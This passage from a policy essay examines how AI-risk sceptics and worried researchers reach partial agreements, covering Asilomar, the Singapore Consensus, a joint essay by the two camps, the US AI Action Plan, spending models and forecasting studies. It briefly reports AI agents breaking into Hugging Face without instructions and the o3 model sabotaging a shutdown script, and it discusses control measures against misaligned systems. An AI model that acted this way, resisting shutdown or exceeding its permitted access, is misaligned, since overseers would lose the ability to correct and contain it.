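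People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about cases. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Legislators do this when they tell an agency to leave "a margin of safety" and let its officials decide how wide it should be. The legislators' agreement is real, but people who took no part in it decide most of what it means in practice.

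Alexander's claim about 2015 was mostly about a specific action, hiring a couple of researchers. The open letter of that January was closer to an agreement on a principle.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted researchers concerned with present harms to work with those concerned about more distant ones. They thought an incompletely theorised agreement made sense when a practical problem was urgent and nobody was likely to settle the underlying dispute soon. Their candidates for such agreements were norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and limits on tools that let governments or companies shape what people think. These are all policies, so the idea applies well beyond the modest programme.

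They drew on history for encouragement. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals, built links with Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003 and, by their account, missed a chance to influence policy.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that nobody knows when such an agreement will fail, because nobody has examined where the parties' reasons diverge. The agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome was a text so vague that it hides the disagreement and produces no action.

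The endangered species example shows how such an agreement breaks down. If chemists test a plant and find nothing useful, the person who hoped for a medicine no longer has a reason to protect it, while the person who values species for themselves still does. An agreement therefore lasts as long as everyone's reasons support the same action. The missile treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. By then it had come to worry more about attacks from smaller states, against which missile defences looked useful.

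### The Asilomar principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are almost purely an agreement on principles. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, executives and philosophers to the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. The organisers drafted a list from existing reports, had attendees revise it in small groups, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. LeCun, Hassabis and Musk signed them, and thousands of others did so later.

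The 90% rule didn't guarantee that anyone in the room agreed with all 23 principles. If a different tenth of the room rejected each principle, ten principles would be enough for everyone to have rejected one, and with 23, everyone could have rejected at least two. The dissenters probably overlapped a good deal, and people who signed the finished list presumably accepted most of it.

People on both sides could sign the principles largely because of how they were worded. One principle calls for funding research on the beneficial use of AI, which amounts to the modest programme with no budget specified. Another requires people to plan for catastrophic and existential risks with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Under that wording, a signatory who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero can do almost nothing, while one who puts it at 10% can demand an enormous effort. A third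 requires strict control of AI that improves itself, without specifying who would impose that control. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that created no legal duties.

To reach this much agreement, the organisers had left out dates, sums of money and any means of enforcement. They also had very few attendees from China. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology policy, counted more than 150 attendees, of whom only Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, worked for a Chinese institution.

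### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had broader Chinese participation. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The text they published in May lists research problems: how to measure a system's risks, how to build a system that does what its makers intend, and how to monitor it and step in once people are using it.

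The text also explains why rivals might share such work. Competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because any crash puts passengers off flying. Similarly, a Chinese and an American company could both gain from a reliable way to check what a model can do, without either revealing how to build a stronger one.

The paper sets out the modest programme on an international scale. It is strictly technical and recommends no bans. It doesn't address who should pay, how fast AI should advance or what any government should require, which is probably why its authors could include Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, which by then wanted a worldwide halt. Rumman Chowdhury, who is best known for work on algorithmic bias, is also an author.

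LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the firmest sceptics, did not co-write the Singapore Consensus, and most of the people who did already worked on AI safety or governance. The document is therefore good evidence that Chinese and American researchers can agree on an agenda, but only weak evidence about people who doubt that the agenda is needed.

### Two opposing camps write an essay together

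The best text for this question is a short essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the magazine Asterisk published on 12 November 2025. It sets out eleven points of agreement between two groups that had been arguing for months. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

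The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher at Anthropic, attended in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. According to a note in the Asterisk essay, Carlini then brought both camps together and wrote a first draft from conversations with them. The others rewrote it several times until they were all satisfied that it represented their views.

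So every author had a veto, which is stricter than the 90% rule at Asilomar. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had published a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two positions. The joint essay doesn't contradict that section, because the two camps looked for things that both of their existing forecasts implied. A middle ground would have been a compromise forecast, perhaps with superintelligence arriving at half the speed, and neither camp would have believed it.

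The agreement on research is more specific than anything Alexander described in 2015. Both camps agree that nobody has solved alignment, even for current systems, and that it is important to invest in research on it. They name four subjects: checking the reasoning that models write out before they answer, studying how models work inside, supervising AI on work that people find hard to judge, and learning how training carries over to new situations.

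Many sceptics would resist their next conclusion, that on the current path AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They argue that people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not rely on alignment "as our last (or only) line of defense". The agents that broke into Hugging Face eight months later are a fair example of what they had in mind.

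The second line of defence is control in the narrower sense of limiting the damage a misaligned system can do. The two camps had already disagreed about whether such measures would still work on much more capable AI, and some invented numbers show what depends on the answer. Suppose that alignment fails in one case in ten, that the other safeguards also fail in one case in ten, and that the failures are independent. Both then fail together in one case in a hundred:

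0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the safeguards to hold, so they see alignment as helpful but only one measure among several. The other camp expects something closer to superhuman AI defeating the safeguards nine times in ten. If alignment fails one time in ten, the chance that both fail is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and the only way to bring it back to about 1% is to make alignment roughly ten times as reliable. Both camps can therefore sign the same statement about funding alignment research while disagreeing about whether anything important depends on its success.

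Everyone also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. A footnote from the "AI 2027" side adds that it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once people have rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controlling AI to remain a large part of people's jobs. The agreement covers current AI and would need to be renegotiated if alignment research ever succeeded.

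### Past the modest programme

Besides supporting research, the authors wrote that the law should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should examine systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. They wanted legal safe harbours for outside researchers, so that companies couldn't sue them for testing products. They also wanted governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for any company secretly making very rapid progress.

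None of this is a ban, but a legal duty to disclose is still a regulation, so someone who supports control research because it needs no new laws could not have signed. Both camps could sign because disclosure is useful under either forecast. It gives the public a chance to notice if AI begins to improve itself, as Kokotajlo expects, and it helps people deal with the ordinary faults that Narayanan expects.

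The essay doesn't mention a pause, licences for new models, limits on open models or the probability of a catastrophe, and it gives no figure for how much research is enough. It has only six authors, and none of them spoke for the sceptics who reject regulation, for those who want superintelligence prohibited, or for the critics who see the harm in what companies do now. Some of those critics reject the terms of the discussion. In November 2026 Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, gave a talk to teachers called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). An agreement between people who think AI is normal and people who think superintelligence is coming settles very little for someone who accepts neither view.

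Both camps have since published opposing views on what the essay left out. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues against such intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Nuclear controls worked, they argue, to the extent they did, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the best open models are only months behind the closed ones. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to keep adding restrictions, until officials were deciding which research people could publish. Narayanan and Kapoor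 would rather make hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers harder to attack.

In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. According to the AI Futures Project's list of posts, the group published proposals for regulating AI within the United States in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

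The two camps did agree, but only on roughly what the essay covers. They still share an interest in alignment research and in disclosure, and they disagree about nearly every stronger measure. The essay is not evidence that the normal-technology camp would accept limits on AI development, because its authors deliberately left that position out.

### How the shared forecasts have fared

The essay also contains forecasts that can be used to test the two camps' shared view of the near future. They all expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Strong AGI, which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and cheaper, would probably not have arrived, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science".

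The forecast about jobs was holding in spring 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was average.

The forecast about science already looks wrong. On 20 November 2026, just over a year after the essay appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The communities that maintain Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, verified it, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A week earlier, forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035.

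A strict reader could still defend the forecast, but only weakly. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so Claude didn't work independently, and mathematics is not a natural science. But Alpöge has said that Claude was far ahead by the end, and more than two years of the forecast period remained. An AI that can outpace a professional mathematician on the most famous problem in the subject is unlikely to need one for every lesser problem until 2029.

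Three months before the proof, Kapoor, Narayanan and a large group of colleagues had published evidence pointing the other way. As they describe in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. They then gave the questions to leading AI agents, with thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

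The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never really changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found a problem, they mostly added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, and that the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. They also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself. Still, their team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs, which show failures of judgement that don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

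The two results are more compatible than they seem. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so an AI can keep trying without anyone's help, but there is no comparable check for whether a research direction is promising. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Kapoor and Narayanan also expect fast progress on such tasks, but the two sides disagree about how much of AI research consists of them.

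Kapoor and Narayanan appeal here to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If AI does half of AI research a hundred times as fast as before, the research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If AI's share is 90%, the whole goes about nine times as fast, and at 99%, about fifty times. The joint essay is right that a hundredfold gain in some tasks can produce a small gain overall, but only while a large part of the work is hard to automate. It predicted that partial automation would speed up research, but not dramatically. Amodei's account of progress since the summer of 2026 suggests that AI's share of the research at Anthropic may already be high enough to make that prediction wrong there.

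Kokotajlo has moved furthest from the shared forecasts. At the time of the essay, his median date for strong AGI was 2030, compared with 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. He therefore agreed only narrowly that it would probably not come before 2029. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's date moved earlier by a similar amount. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. By late November, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

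Narayanan has changed his position much less. In a July keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the normal-technology view was correct unless a discontinuity occurred, such as AI that improves itself, and that people should take that possibility seriously.

One author no longer supports one of the shared forecasts, and there is now a very large counterexample to another. The agreement on research has survived because the authors chose measures that would make sense whichever forecast proved right. An incompletely theorised agreement has this strength, but as the authors' expectations diverge, they will want to add more to it and their additions will have less in common.

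### A deregulatory plan with a research programme in it

The joint essay recommended research but came with no government money to pay for it. The White House had already proposed some funding in July 2025, in *America's AI Action Plan*, which appeared over the names of David Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Unlike the essay, the plan is mainly about winning a race with China by building data centres faster, exporting American AI and removing rules. Federal agencies were to look for regulations that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws before giving that state money for AI.

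The measures for speeding up innovation include a short passage on interpretability, control and robustness (a system's ability to withstand attempts to mislead it). The passage acknowledges that people often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and argues that this makes AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests AI models. It also proposes events where academics would try to find faults in AI systems.

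This plan is very close to the programme that Alexander said both sides wanted. The research is technical and starts early, and the plan proposes no ban and doesn't mention extinction. Its whole justification is the sceptics' engineering argument that the army can't rely on a machine nobody understands.

Some people who worry about AI risk were pleased with the plan. Anthropic welcomed the passage on the day the plan appeared, though it said the country still needed transparency rules for the leading developers. Mowshowitz disliked the rhetoric about racing but called his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". Dozens of labour, consumer and environmental groups opposed the plan and issued a rival "People's AI Action Plan", accusing the White House of serving the technology industry. The government had collected more than 10,000 public comments beforehand, so critics could give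 their views, but it didn't need their consent. The plan even called for deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. People on both sides liked parts of the plan, but that is weaker evidence of agreement than a text they wrote together.

The plan also came without a budget, which only Congress can provide. That spring the President had asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, though his request largely spared AI. Congress refused most of the cut in January 2026. DARPA started funding work on explaining AI decisions in 2017 and on robustness after that, so a new DARPA grant on these subjects doesn't show that the plan changed anything. The clearest follow-through has been in testing, which is useful but measures weaknesses without fixing them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models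 from the Chinese company DeepSeek much easier to hijack than American ones.

The deregulatory half moved faster. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This is partly because a president can order a lawsuit in a day, while research needs appropriations, staff and years of work. But even the cheap measures that both camps had endorsed made little progress in Washington. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or safe harbours for safety research, the last of which would cost the government almost nothing.

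Whether research served as a substitute for rules depends on what would have happened without it. In January 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, which had required developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models. The plan proposed research six months later, so that requirement was not given up in exchange for it. The plan also included some restrictions, calling for tighter enforcement of chip export controls and for screening the customers of companies that make DNA to order. But for AI developers, it proposed research and voluntary testing where the previous government had begun to impose duties. People worried about AI risk who had asked only for research would have had no grounds for complaint, even though the plan committed no money to it.

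The politics have since shifted a little. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, responded to the plan with a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. He released it on 10 September 2025, the day of the subcommittee hearing that the committee later printed as *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). A year after he released that bill, Semafor reported that Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. Cruz described the unpublished draft as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar, describing the same draft, spoke of guardrails for the risks of AI systems in general.

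## What agreement leaves open about scale and urgency

People can agree to fund some research on controlling AI without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because any estimate above the break-even probability justifies the funding. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, quote a sceptical forecaster who wanted the same policy whether AI had a 1% or a 25% chance of killing 60% of humanity, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That reasoning is sound if the only choice is whether to act, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend or how soon.

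### How much each side should want

The invented example in the small-chance argument fixed the cost of the research at $10 million, so a funder could only accept or refuse. Suppose instead that the funder chooses the total, x, and that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Let the share of the risk that the research removes be

r(x) = 0.2x ÷ (x + $2 billion)

The first $10 million removes about 0.1% of the risk, as it did before. Spending $2 billion removes 10%, and no amount of money removes more than 20%. The loss, L, is still $100 trillion. The funder should keep spending until another dollar brings only a dollar of expected benefit, which happens at

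x = √(p × L × 0.2 × $2 billion) − $2 billion

For a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, the square root is $6.3 billion, so the best total is about $4.3 billion. For a worried person who puts it at 10%, the best total is about $61 billion, fourteen times as much. Going from the lower total to the higher one costs $57 billion and removes another 5.7% of the risk. The worried person values that reduction at $570 billion. The sceptic values it at $5.7 billion, so would think nine-tenths of the extra money wasted.

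The sceptic's own figure is also surprisingly high, at 430 times Musk's 2015 gift and more than twice what the main philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026. It is modest only compared with the AI industry's spending. With these inputs, only people who put the risk between 0.01% and 0.011% should want to spend something but less than $100 million.

All of this depends on numbers that nobody knows. The table changes some of them.

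| Assumption | Best total at 0.1% risk | Best total at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.3 billion | $61 billion |
| The loss is ten times as large | $18 billion | $198 billion |
| Each dollar could do $5 of good elsewhere | $0.8 billion | $26 billion |
| Research can remove at most 0.2% of the risk | Nothing | $4.3 billion |
| At most 0.2%, and $20 million replaces $2 billion in the formula | $43 million | $610 million |

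In the last row, the first dollar does as much good as in the first row, but useful work runs out a hundred times sooner. The sceptic then wants $43 million, enough to pay a few dozen researchers for several years, which is close to what Alexander described. So a sceptic at 0.1% who wants only a small programme needs another reason, such as Ng's view that there isn't much useful work to do yet.

The formula also treats p as a known number. CSET, the Georgetown centre that hosted the 2025 workshop between the two camps, objects that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability can hide. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET suggests giving decision-makers both the lower and the upper figure.

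Someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% would then get best totals ranging from $4.3 billion to $61 billion, and would need some other rule to choose among them. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 5% and a best total of $43 billion, much nearer to the worried person's answer. A funder who is unsure which side is right therefore can't compromise by spending a little.

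### An economist's estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked the same question about the United States. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. The risk is 1% if they do nothing. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP removes half of that half. If *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

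0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^g

Jones values each life at $10 million, a standard figure for American government agencies and about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The main calculation gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, or more than $2 trillion. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

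The main result is inconsistent with the model's own inputs. The model sets GDP equal to consumption, at about $56,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of that for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. That spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, far less than it costs.

The fault seems to be that the equations count the cost of only one year of spending, when the spending lasts ten. With all ten years counted, the first dollar returns only about 60 cents, so the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The same fault inflates the averages from the 10 million runs. Large spending could still make sense if the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, the median in several surveys of AI researchers, the first dollar would return $2 to $3.

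Jones opens by calculating that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10% of income a year, but only on measures that remove the whole risk. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, but concedes there is little sense that this was the right amount.

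Comparing Jones's model with the invented example is still useful because they make nearly opposite assumptions. Valuing every American life at $10 million gives a loss of about $3.4 quadrillion, 34 times the $100 trillion in the example. But in Jones's model it takes a year's GDP, roughly $29 trillion, to remove a quarter of the risk, while the example removes a tenth for $2 billion. According to Jones, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending. Jones has no data on how much the spending would reduce the risk, so the paper doesn't establish that a sceptic should support large spending.

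### Equal odds, different deadlines

The example doesn't set a timescale, since x is a total that could be spent over five years or fifty. Two people might both put the risk at 10% and so want $61 billion of research. If one expects the danger in 5 years, the money has to be spent at about $12 billion a year, while if the other expects it in 50 years, $1.2 billion a year is enough. They agree on the odds and the total, but the first will think the second's pace is dangerously slow.

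The person with 5 years has a second problem, because a research field takes years to grow. A budget that starts at $1 billion a year and doubles every three years adds up to roughly $9 billion over 5 years, but well over $100 billion over 15. The person with the short deadline must either accept much less research than the formula recommends or find a way to get more time. Someone with a long deadline can spend the early years training people and choosing problems, as Ord advised.

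Jones found the same pattern when varying the deadline. The model's recommended spending is 16.9% of GDP a year if the risk is 5 years away and 10.2% if it is 20 years away. Both figures are too high for the reason already given, but after correction the recommended spending would still be higher for the nearer risk.

The speed of takeoff matters separately from the date because it affects how much warning people get. Suppose the necessary research takes five years. If obvious failures come at least five years before a catastrophe, people can wait for them before starting, even without knowing the date. If a hard takeoff leaves only six months between the failures and the catastrophe, the work has to start five years before a date nobody knows, which means starting now unless the next five years look safe.

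Recent forecasts differ widely on when advanced AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Its panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

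The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours.

Scale and urgency are separate questions, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. In May and June, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about progress up to 2030.

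| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median experts' figures. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said that fast progress was more dangerous because it left less time for policy and society to adapt. Someone who comes to expect superintelligence sooner therefore has a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. Someone can become more pessimistic about controlling it, though, and still expect it to be a century away.

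### Two months of argument

The two sides may not agree on the odds even after explaining their reasoning to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. In 2022 it held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Critics said that the participants hadn't discussed AI for long enough, or that some had barely encountered the arguments before.

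The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 worried people, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk.

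Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than the least worried member of the other group. Estimates moved only slightly, and little of that was due to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI.

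Each group could list the other's main arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding probably wasn't what caused their disagreement. That counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The sceptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants gave such reasoning more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either outlook is.

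The most interesting result came from a question that one participant suggested. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a very large fall in human well-being, and extended the period to a thousand years.

| Period | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
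| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a median, so the rows don't add up exactly. The two groups' estimates are close over the whole period, but they differ on timing. The worried participants think the harm, if it comes, will most likely come this century, while the sceptics spread the risk over many generations. The median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said never.

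So part of the apparent dispute about scale is about urgency. A sceptic who expects trouble in the twenty-third century can take it seriously and still see no reason to hurry. But timing doesn't explain everything, because the groups also disagreed about how bad the outcome would be. Their median estimates of the chance that AI deliberately causes extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. Their estimates for milder outcomes were much closer.

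### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates, and forecast how likely each event was and what they would believe if it happened. The table gives the medians for six events. The groups' initial estimates were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (worried / sceptics) | Risk estimate if it does (worried / sceptics) |
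|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
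| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

The first event did most to bring the groups together, but for a typical pair, knowing the answer would close only about one percentage point of a gap of nearly 23. Most of that would come from the worried person lowering their estimate if the evaluator found nothing. If the evaluator did find these abilities, the sceptics' estimates would rise tenfold, which in the spending example would raise their best total from $4.3 billion to $18 billion. But they thought this very unlikely, as they had to for their estimates to be consistent. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

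Both groups can want this research, but they disagree about how much its success would reduce the risk. An agreed solution to alignment would cut the worried group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

One event on the list has clearly happened. The mathematics question covered the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize and include the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof with Claude came more than three years before the deadline and much sooner than the institute's later panel expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

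Yet the participants in 2023 had rated this event as almost irrelevant to the risk, and the sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the worried participants did. The participants may have been right that an AI's skill at mathematics is weak evidence of whether people can control it, but it is better evidence about timing. Someone who had not expected such a proof until the late 2030s has a reason to bring other forecasts forward too, without changing their view of the eventual outcome.

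The evidence on the evaluator question is less complete. That question required an evaluator to conclude that AI had all three abilities outside the laboratory. The break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to acquiring resources, and the o3 model's sabotage of a shutdown script is relevant to evading shutdown, but neither incident meets that standard. The sceptics would also have been worried if a developer disabled or destroyed an expensive model after it sought power. The break-in comes closer to that event because hacking without instructions counted as seeking power, but the event also required the developer to disable or destroy the model.

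The other events in the table offer little comfort to people worried about AI. There is no agreed solution to alignment. Soares, one of the five named researchers, doesn't seem reassured. The major powers have not gone to war with one another. The superforecasters' question can't be settled before 2030, when they are due to answer it again, but they have already raised their forecast of AI's importance. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' average rose about half as much, from 7.86 to 8.06.

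People are also poor judges of how they will react to such events. When participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two successive deadly AI disasters, the worried group's median estimate of the risk after those disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their initial estimate. Some may have reasoned that early disasters would frighten governments into acting.

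Past accuracy doesn't yet favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from the 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall. Both groups sometimes expected AI progress much later than it came. The specialists had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.
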